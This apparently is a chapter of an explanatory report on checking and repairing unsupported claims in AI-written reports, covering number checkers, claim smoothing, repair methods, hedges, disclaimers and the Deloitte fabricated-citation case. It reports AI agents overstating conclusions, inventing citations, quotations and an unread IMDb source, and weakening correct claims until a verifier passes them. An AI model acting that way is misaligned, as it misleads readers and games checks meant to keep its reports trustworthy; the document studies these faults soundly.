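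One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match in the files was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker did not certify the claim.

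The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The word score excludes the most misattributed numbers. Without the decoys, the checker would have certified more of the traceable numbers at the same precision, but it would also have certified 18.9% of the deliberately altered values instead of 1.3%.

The tradeoff is that the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. Of the 126 real claims in the sample that it did not certify, people judged 80 traceable, so "not verified" does not mean false. Some of the missed claims came from sentences crowded with numbers, which diluted the word score. Others came from dense grids of similar results, or matched a log line better than the correct entry. These misses result from labels and layout and are not evidence of misconduct.

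#### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning.

| Method | Accepts in total | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 |
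| Context-and-decoy checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and model both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |

The model found nearly all the traceable numbers, including many that the checker could not certify. It was worse at rejecting numbers from the wrong source. In the full sample, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. When a plausible sentence appears beside the right value, a model can easily miss that the value is a standard deviation.

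On these 129 numbers, requiring the checker and the model to agree kept all 51 traceable numbers that the checker had certified and removed five of its six mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. Of the numbers that only the model accepted, 80% were traceable, which is too low for a final verdict but high enough to decide what a person should read first. The model also depends on the checker's search, since it was given only three entries per number.

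The labels have some weaknesses. Both annotators belonged to the research team. On the 48 claims they both labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75, rising to 0.89 after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, 15 of the new labels matched. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the share of traceable numbers may be a little too high.

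Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker's recall on labelled claims was about the same for Sol as for the other agents. Traceability can't be the whole explanation, because a checker that finds a third to a half of traceable numbers could not certify 76% of any agent's numbers, even if all of them were traceable. The checker must work better on the files of those two agents, so part of the gap probably comes from clearer labels.

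Clear labels are useful anyway, because an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" is easier to match to a sentence than a bare number in a log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest inserting values into the report from the result files instead of retyping them, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution they saw. A company can do the same with a call count or a meter reading, though someone still has to link each sentence to the right field.

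The count of 114 failed submissions needs more caution than the claim-level results because it comes from a single judge, GPT-6 Astra. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Each judge was consistent with itself, so repeating one judge's grading would not have revealed the disagreement.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence behind them

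A report can pass all the checks described so far and still mislead. Suppose a water company's report concludes that replacing bearings every year prevents stoppages, and cites two pumping stations where stoppages fell after a switch to yearly replacement. Both citations are accurate, but a third document, which the report cites for something else, describes a station where the switch made no difference. A verifier that compares the conclusion only with its two citations may never check that document.

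Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this fault smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence. The evidence supports at least part of the claim, but the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. A checker can detect this kind of overstatement only by reading all the sources together.

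Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and limits.
2. Search every document the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that a sceptic would raise.
3. Identify the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance.
4. Sort the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point sit side by side.
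5. Score the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Smallest repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or certainty, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

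The score does not depend on counting documents for and against, because one sound counterexample disproves "always works" however many documents support it, but does not disprove "can work". The station where nothing changed would therefore count heavily against "prevents stoppages" and hardly at all against "has sometimes reduced stoppages".

In one report, an agent described three techniques for making a model cheaper to run and concluded that together they would prevent any sharp rise in delays. Each technique had evidence in particular settings, but no source had tested all three together, and the conclusion scored 3. Another report stated that a method of training on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data. The sources showed only that the method can reduce the problem, and this claim scored 5.

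Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The largest set has 65 questions about AI research, and gave these results:

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
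| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The GPT and Claude models used web search, and QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents. The percentages cover only main conclusions, so the share of all statements in Gemini's reports that were too strong could differ from 93%. Gemini also cited the most documents, about 39 per report compared with fewer than ten for Luna. The number of sources is probably not the main cause of smoothing, because within any one system, reports that cited more documents had hardly any more of it.

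GPT-5-mini performs the first four steps, and GPT-5 gives the score. To check the scores, two of the researchers rated 73 claims by hand. GPT-5 matched one of them exactly on 56% of the claims and came within one point on 93%. The two researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate, matching exactly on 58% and coming within one point on 96%.

That agreement is weaker at the threshold that matters most. The same annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. If that holds for the full test, a person would judge that many of the "materially smoothed" claims need at most an added caveat. The average score also depends heavily on the judge. For the same claims by Luna, GPT-5's average was 1.71, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 2.33, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 2.88 and the annotator's was 1.96.

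The order of the systems is more trustworthy. The hand-rated claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research, and the annotator and all three model judges ranked them in that order, from lowest to highest. The size of the gaps is less certain, since the annotator scored Gemini 0.75 points above Luna and the model judges scored it 1.33 to 1.54 points above. Favouritism by GPT-5 towards Luna, which OpenAI also makes, is unlikely to explain the gaps because they were even larger with the judges from Google and Anthropic.

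There is less evidence that the search in the second step finds the right material. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the collected evidence to Luna and Sonnet 5 and had them revise their reports. Scores on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without the evidence. But the reports also became two to three times as long, which can raise such scores by itself. The test also does not show whether the search missed contrary evidence. If it did, a smoothed claim would look sound.

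This seems to happen partly because the agents don't read most of what they cite. In this test, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the other pages, Luna worked from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which would rarely include a limitation stated in the body of a paper.

Singha Roy and colleagues then supplied the full text of the cited documents, added instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence, or did both. The percentages below are the shares of claims that scored 3 or more.

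| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The same judge scored every condition, so its strictness affects this comparison less than it affects the percentages themselves. Instructions alone did little for Luna, presumably because a model can't report a limitation it has never read. Both models made fewer than half as many materially smoothed claims when they had the documents and were instructed to use them.

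## Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim that fails

When a claim fails its check, an editor can do one of five things with it:

- find evidence that supports it, such as a fitter's report on the bearing, and add that to the record
- delete it
- replace it with words from the source, such as the operator's "restarted pump 2 about 03:00"
- narrow it to the part the record supports, so that "failed" becomes "stopped"
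- state the gap, by writing that the record does not establish the cause

Attaching a warning to the bearing would still leave it in the report, so this is not a sixth option. All five options have drawbacks. Finding evidence takes time, deletion can remove sound material, and any new wording can introduce a new error.

### Three repairs on the same answers

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University compared deletion, replacement and rewriting. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. A verifier then scored the 7,926 claims in those answers and sent 3,014 of them for repair.

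Deletion removed all 3,014 failed claims. Replacement swapped each failed claim for the source fragment that shared the most words with it, and dropped the claim if the fragment failed a second check. Rewriting used a small model to reword each failed claim. If the new wording failed, it tried replacement, and if that failed too, it dropped the claim. The second check rejected text containing numbers, dates or names missing from the source, then ran the verifier again.

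Three models from different families judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
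| Answers judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and rewriting the least. That order partly reflects the design, because deletion removes everything the verifier flags, while the other methods put back some text that a judge can mark as unsupported. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Deletion cut the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. The judges were also far too strict. Human annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as clean, but before any repair Qwen passed only 26% of those and Gemma 2%.

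One answer about a defendant included the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed the whole sentence. Replacing it gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison".

Deletion lost the prison term only because the software treated the whole sentence as one claim. If it had separated the date from the prison term, deletion would have given the same result as rewriting, without a model having to write anything. Deletion therefore removes much less supported information when sentences are carefully split into separate claims.

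A replacement can be accurate but address a different subject from the original claim. In one example from the study, a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming" replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance. The study counts the new sentence as text kept, although it doesn't describe the ambiance. In the pump report, an editor would make a similar mistake by replacing the claim about the worn bearing with the service date from E3.

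The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited. The verifier was responsible for most of these edits. Only 40% of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations overlapped a passage that an annotator had marked as unsupported. Annotators miss things, so some of the edits may have been right, but there is no way to tell how many from the data.

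Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, complete or fluent, so they decline to recommend any of the three methods. They also point out that a system can always improve its score by deleting more.

Deleting every claim that fails can remove most of a response. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested conformal filtering, which deletes claims that score below a threshold. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of responses should contain only supported claims. With a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% of responses met that standard, up from 56% to 76% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the responses empty. Empty responses counted as successes because they contain no unsupported claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026)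 proposes reporting how many responses still have content, and whether that content is enough to answer the question. The first study used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, and a better first draft would lose fewer claims.

### Narrowing a claim

Making a doubtful claim less specific keeps more information than deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests a method in which a model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. A birth date of 24 July 1897 might become July 1897, or 1897.

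The paper measures a claim's information by how much it narrows down whom the claim could describe. If a database lists N people and n of them fit the claim, the score is 1 − log(n)/log(N). Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores about 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" therefore keeps roughly 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Across five models, answers had fewer errors when claims were made more general than when they were deleted, comparing answers that kept the same amount of information. The average improvement was about 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects.

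The method relies on the model's confidence in its claims rather than on an evidence record, and Goren and colleagues warn against treating a less specific claim as a verified fact. In the pump report, "a worn bearing" might become "a mechanical fault" and then "a fault". A model could be very confident in "a fault", but E1 shows only that the pump stopped. An editor should start from the evidence and write what it supports, because making the draft vaguer until it feels safe can leave an unsupported cause in place.

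### When correction adds errors

In a cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues tracked each failed claim to the final answer. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and a cheaper model checked each claim against four European guidelines. Refuted claims went back to GPT-5.4 for up to three rounds of rewriting. They ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, producing 1,920 final answers.

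The researchers told GPT-5.4 not to hedge, because hedged wording can keep the verifier from catching an error. If a guideline recommends surgery at 50 mm and the draft says 55 mm, a verifier can refute the draft. But "surgery may be worth considering at around 55 mm in some patients" contradicts almost nothing in the guideline, and a reader will still remember the 55. This reason applies only to doubt that the drafter adds, so the "about" in E2 has to stay because it is part of the evidence.

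Masimov and colleagues then audited all 606 refutations from the first check by hand. Only 284 concerned true hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were the verifier's own mistakes. In 50 cases the claim was correct according to another source, and in 37 it followed a different version of the guideline. Many of the 606 were repeats, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct claims and recorded what happened to each.

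| Outcome | Genuine errors (59) | Sound claims the verifier refuted (75) | Other source or guideline version (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 | 9 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Made wrong by the rewrite | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 |

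Correction fixed about two thirds of the genuine errors, but 15 of the 19 claims it damaged were correct before the verifier flagged them. A model that has to fix a fault that isn't there may change a correct figure to a wrong one, or weaken the claim until it passes the verifier. Of the 36 weakened claims, 28 had not contradicted the guidelines. The ban on hedging also applied to the rewrites, but it did not prevent this weakening.

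At the end, the verifier still refuted 76 claims, of which 49 were actual errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 (35%). Even so, the errors affected only 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%), a large improvement on a first draft with 284.

The 1.7% leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. A doctor on the team reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers estimate from this review that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), which would be about 450 of 14,274. The share of final answers containing an error is therefore probably well above 1.7%.

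Checking with a second model before each rewrite would have prevented some of the damage. When the researchers showed a stronger model the same passages, it did not refute 20 of the 44 claim instances that correction spoiled.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) reports a small human evaluation of another system that supports the same conclusion. Evaluators looked at 30 corrected answers, which had started with an average of 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones. The system corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, it fixes about 1.6 errors per answer and loses about 1.2 correct claims, although some of the lost claims may have been left out rather than made incorrect.

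### Asking a model to look again

The easiest repair is to ask the model to review its own draft. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

Whether revision helps depends on how good the first draft was. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

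(1 − A)R − AH

Llama 3.1 70B got 89% of the reading questions right at first. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones. Because far more answers were right than wrong, revision fixed 122 answers and broke 159. If 95% of the claims in a report are sound and revision again fixes 35% of the unsound ones, it does net harm when it breaks more than 1.8% of the sound ones. Revision can also break many right answers even when overall accuracy rises. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on arithmetic, but revision overturned 19% of the answers it had got right.

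Such failures may occur partly because the reviewer reads the draft and the evidence together. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, argue that a model that sees an invented claim may read it into the source. In their test on photographs, ordinary self-correction raised the share of captions naming an absent object from 7% to 8%. That increase is hardly larger than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

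Their remedy has better support. The model listed the facts in the source before any draft existed, listed the draft's claims separately, and repaired the claims that matched worst. The rate of captions that mentioned an absent object fell to 5%. The team also tried this on situation reports about five disasters, written from news, social media posts and images. The share of reported facts that matched the known facts rose from 0.65 to 0.96, and the reports covered slightly more of the known facts. One repair changed "in some areas" to "Creston, North Carolina", so a good repair can make a report more specific. A human checker can use the same method by listing the facts in E1 to E4 before reading the draft.

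To correct a failed claim, a model usually needs evidence it doesn't have, and another turn doesn't supply any. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B small tables with one missing value and a tool that could look it up. In 33 of 512 responses, the model gave a definite answer that depended on the missing value. Bronder replayed those 33 cases with different replies from the tool. The model always withdrew its answer when the reply ruled it out and always kept it when the reply confirmed it. A reply of the same length with no information changed none of the 33 answers.

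In a related test, 11 of 21 unsupported answers were right by luck. Looking up the values confirmed those 11 and corrected the other ten, whereas deletion would have removed all 21. However, the tasks were artificial, and the other model that Bronder tested never made the mistake.

Revising a whole report is riskier than revising one claim. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents for specific changes to their reports. The agents made over 90% of the changes but damaged 16% to 28% of what the earlier draft had covered, and their citations mostly became less accurate. When asked only to reflect and revise, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

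Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, found that specific feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points in the first round. Their agents rewrote the report from scratch every time, and in the next round they lost up to 24% of the criteria they had already met. When Chen and colleagues had a separate model edit the reports of OpenAI's agent, the damage fell from about 30% to 11%, though the citations still got worse. Many of these agents ran on models that are now old, but the lesson for an editor is easy to apply, which is to change only the claim that failed.

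### A decision rule

These results suggest the following order of work for each flagged claim:

1. Read the relevant items in the record and confirm that the claim fails. If it is sound, leave it. If only the citation is wrong, change the citation.
2. If the claim matters, look for evidence outside the record. Give anything you find a number, add it to a new version of the record, and make the claim match it.
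3. If the record supports part of the claim, or gives a different value, write what the record supports. Use the source's own words where the exact wording matters.
4. If the record supports none of it, delete it.
5. If readers will look for the missing fact, write that the record does not establish it.
6. Check the new wording as you would a new claim, along with anything else in the report that relied on the old one.

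The first step comes first because more than half the flags were wrong in both the Leiden and the cardiology studies. The second comes before deletion because an unsupported claim may be true, and may be the most important one in the report. The last step is easy to skip. If the report recommends new bearings for every pump because of the claim about the worn bearing, deleting that claim means deleting the recommendation too.

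Software can do much of the deleting, replacing and rewriting, but it should not keep rewriting a claim until the verifier passes it. If the first rewrite fails, a person should read the evidence and decide what to do with the claim.

### The pump draft

Before changing the one-sentence draft about the pump, the company should ask the operator what happened and look for pressure readings or an inspection report. Suppose nobody has anything to add by the time the report is due.

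| Claim in the draft | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 2 stopped at 02:14 | None | The claim, with E1 |
| The stop was a failure of the pump | Narrow | "Stopped" |
| A worn bearing was the cause | Delete and state the gap | Cause not established |
| The stop cut off the supply to homes | Narrow | Calls about low pressure, with E4 |
| About 1,200 homes lost supply | Delete and state the gap | Number of homes not established |
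| The restart came at 03:00 | Narrow | "About 03:00", with E2 |
| An engineer did the restart | Delete | Nothing |
| Supply returned with the restart | Delete | Nothing |

Deletion alone would have left "Pump 2 stopped at 02:14", which is fully supported but of little use to a manager. Few readers will want the detail about the engineer, so the report doesn't need to say that it is missing. The last claim doesn't need such a note either, because the times of the calls already show that complaints continued after the restart.

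The statement about gaps cites all four items, since it rests on the whole record. Apart from that, the repaired account is almost the same as the earlier one drafted from the fixed record:

> Pump 2 stopped at 02:14 (E1). It restarted at about 03:00, according to an operator's note (E2). Between 02:30 and 04:00 there were 37 calls about low pressure (E4). The record does not establish why the pump stopped or how many homes were affected (E1–E4).

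## Why caveats and new labels do not remove a fabrication

An editor can soften the claim about the worn bearing instead of deleting it: "Pump 2 stopped at 02:14, likely because of a worn bearing, affecting an estimated 1,200 homes." This sounds more careful than the original draft, but E1 to E4 still don't mention a bearing or the number of homes. The edit also adds a false claim, because "estimated" implies that somebody calculated the number when nobody did.

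### Five ways to keep a failed claim

Softening takes five common forms, and most of them add a claim of their own.

| Move | In the pump report | What the new wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This report was drafted with AI and may contain errors" | A true statement that doesn't point to the bearing |
| Hedge | "Likely a worn bearing" | A claim that the evidence favours a bearing over other causes |
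| New status | "An estimated 1,200 homes" | A claim that somebody made an estimate |
| Vague attribution | "Reportedly a worn bearing" | A claim that somebody reported it |
| Substitute citation | "A worn bearing (pump maintenance handbook)" | A claim that the handbook supports this cause for this stop |

The disclaimer is the only one that adds nothing false, and some rules require such a notice. But it covers every claim equally. The time of the stop matches E1 exactly and the bearing is made up, yet the disclaimer gives a reader no reason to doubt the bearing more than the time.

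"Likely" is a claim about evidence. Suppose the company's maintenance records showed that bearings had caused 9 of its last 30 unplanned stops. Even with those records in hand, "likely" would be wrong, because 9 out of 30 is 30%. A weaker word avoids that problem and creates another. "Possibly a worn bearing" is true, since nothing in the record rules a bearing out. Nothing rules out a rat in the switchgear either. By naming only the bearing, the draft implies that there is some reason to suspect it. (The claims that GPT-5.4 weakened to satisfy a verifier in the cardiology study have much the same defect.)

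"Illustrative" is an even odder label than "estimated" in a report on a real event, because pump 2 stopped for an actual reason and a made-up example of one doesn't help a manager. "Reportedly" implies that someone reported the cause, but the operator is the only person in the record who reports anything about the pump, and the operator's note gives no cause.

The handbook is the most dangerous of the five because it may well list worn bearings as a common cause of pump failure. Someone who checks the citation will find a real book that mentions worn bearings, and may not notice that it contains nothing about pump 2.

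### Deloitte's Australian report

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte on the IT system that automates welfare penalties, such as pauses in unemployment payments. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, found that the report cited works that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its US$290,000 fee. Rudge considered the quotation the more serious fault because it amounted to "misstating the law to the Australian government", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

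In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool at the end of the project. They gave the tool a list of sources and some draft citations to complete and format, and also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the client, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These accounts can both be true if the review was quick.

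A corrected version went online in early October. According to its note, quoted by Willison (2025), it replaces the 4 July version and corrects citations and reference list entries. Deloitte removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), and both versions reported widespread problems with the welfare system. The revised version states that the changes "in no way" affect its findings and recommendations, as quoted in Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025).

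Rudge noticed that Deloitte had often replaced one false reference with five to eight new ones. He concluded that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source", according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that two academics whose work appears in the new reference list then questioned its relevance. They were concerned that Deloitte had merely swapped false references for real ones with little or no bearing on welfare compliance.

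Deloitte's letter allows a more innocent explanation, that the AI tool garbled citations staff had supplied. In that case, the right sources were already in the source list, and restoring them would usually produce one real reference for each false one. Five to eight real references for one false one look more like the result of a later search, although a nervous editor might also add extra support to a claim that already had a source. Neither Rudge nor the two academics publicly went through every reference, so nobody outside the firm can say how many claims this affects.

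Deloitte could also be right about many of the findings. Part of its job was to compare the system's code with the legislation, and it could find defects in the code without citing a law journal. But a statement about the law that relied on an invented quotation has lost that support. To tell which findings are still supported, the department would need a list of each false citation, the claim it accompanied, and the current evidence for that claim.

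An editor who adds a source after a claim is written has to make the claim match what the source says. If Rudge is right, Deloitte changed the sources without changing its claims. Someone who searches only for support for a finished sentence will also tend to miss evidence against it.

### What a model's "likely" measures

The model, rather than the editor, often writes the hedge. "Likely" and "possibly" would be of some use if they showed how sure the model was, but they don't.

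Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reliably reflect a model's confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and measuring the share that did not contradict it. Then they averaged that confidence over the sentences containing a given hedge. The test is generous because it doesn't require a model to use hedges the way people do. If "perhaps" always went with 90% confidence, a reader could learn to translate it.

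The hedges did not consistently convey the same level of confidence from one set of questions to another. Within one set, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across sets, but its hedges differed so little in confidence that predicting it was easy.

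Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets, but much of that agreement came from counting having no hedge as a kind of hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

Training can improve the match. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question from a small open model, measured how often the answers contradicted each other, and rewrote each answer with a hedge to suit. An answer with a confidence of 55% to 70% got "likely", and one above 90% got "certain". They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. For a response that makes n assertions, the score is

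F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

where D(a) is how decisive assertion a sounds and C(a) is the model's confidence in it. The researchers average this score over levels of confidence, so that 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to confidence.

| | Score on the main test, three models |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Before training, with a request to express uncertainty | 0.55 to 0.59 |
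| After training, with hedges worked into the sentence | 0.71 to 0.79 |

The best-studied of the three models lost 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, which is a modest price.

In one of the paper's examples, asking a model to express uncertainty produced a new unsupported claim. When asked who directed "Two of Us", the model named Bruce Beresford without a hedge. When the prompt also asked for uncertainty, it named John Henderson, "according to IMDb", and added that it could not be certain. It was answering from memory and had not looked at IMDb. After training, the model answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. That hedge may be faithful, but the answer still gives the reader a third name and no reason to believe it.

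For a report tied to a record, the larger problem is that the score measures how well a hedge matches the model's confidence, and a hedge can match it perfectly with no connection to the evidence. Suppose a well-trained model drafts ten accounts of the pump stoppage, and nine of them give a worn bearing as the cause because engineers often blame bearings in the texts it learned from. Its confidence is 90%, so under the researchers' scheme it writes "very likely". That hedge is faithful, but E1 to E4 still don't mention a bearing.

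Models also choose poor words when a real probability is available, so an editor who has the number should print it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions with known probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and asked them to pick a description from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models mostly picked the same words when asked again, but they did not reliably pick descriptions further up the list for higher probabilities. They did even worse at describing how uncertain each prediction was. Supplying the summary figures directly didn't solve this. Most of the nine were small open models, though GPT-5.4 was among them.

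Readers add further error by interpreting hedges imprecisely and inconsistently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked up to ten people in each of seven languages what range of confidence a hedged answer conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and some readers of the same sentence gave ranges that did not overlap. Asking a model for a percentage instead does not solve the problem, because in multiple-choice tests the percentages that models stated were less well calibrated than their hedges and the other two signals tested.

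### What readers do with warnings

A warning could still be useful if it made people check. The evidence that warnings do this is mixed, and it's weakest for the kind organisations use most.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that gives much more specific warnings than a disclaimer. The interface splits a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims, then marks the claims in the answer that the papers don't support and the claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited model-written text with this interface and with an ordinary one that showed source citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change the text significantly more and were about as confident in the result.

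Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and mental effort, which is plausible. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found that it cluttered the screen.

The finding is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers measured reliance by edit distance, the number of characters a participant changed. Deleting "because of a worn bearing" from a 2,000-word report changes about 0.2% of the text, so a participant who removed the one dangerous claim would look almost as reliant as one who changed nothing. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would also look reliant. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a real but modest effect.

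*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI advice that may be wrong. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its advice on diagnosis. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read.

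Martin-Boyle and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective for law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. Someone who doubts such an answer can rework the problem on the spot. A manager reading about pump 2 can't work out the cause by thinking harder, so a disclaimer would probably help less in an incident report.

More specific cues did better in the review. People caught more errors when they knew where an AI system tended to fail. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations sometimes increased it. Blanchard and colleagues report that explicit statements that no source data exist also changed behaviour. They doubt that an organisation's chatbot would provide such a statement, but an editor can write one, such as "The record does not establish the cause."

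*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some of its 52 survey participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is the most quotable result on disclaimers but also the least reliable. Participants only rated short paragraphs and did not make any decisions with them. They also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, against 3.26 for a banner at the top of the page, so the scale is a poor measure of a real disclaimer's effect.

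### What happens to a qualifier in the next summary

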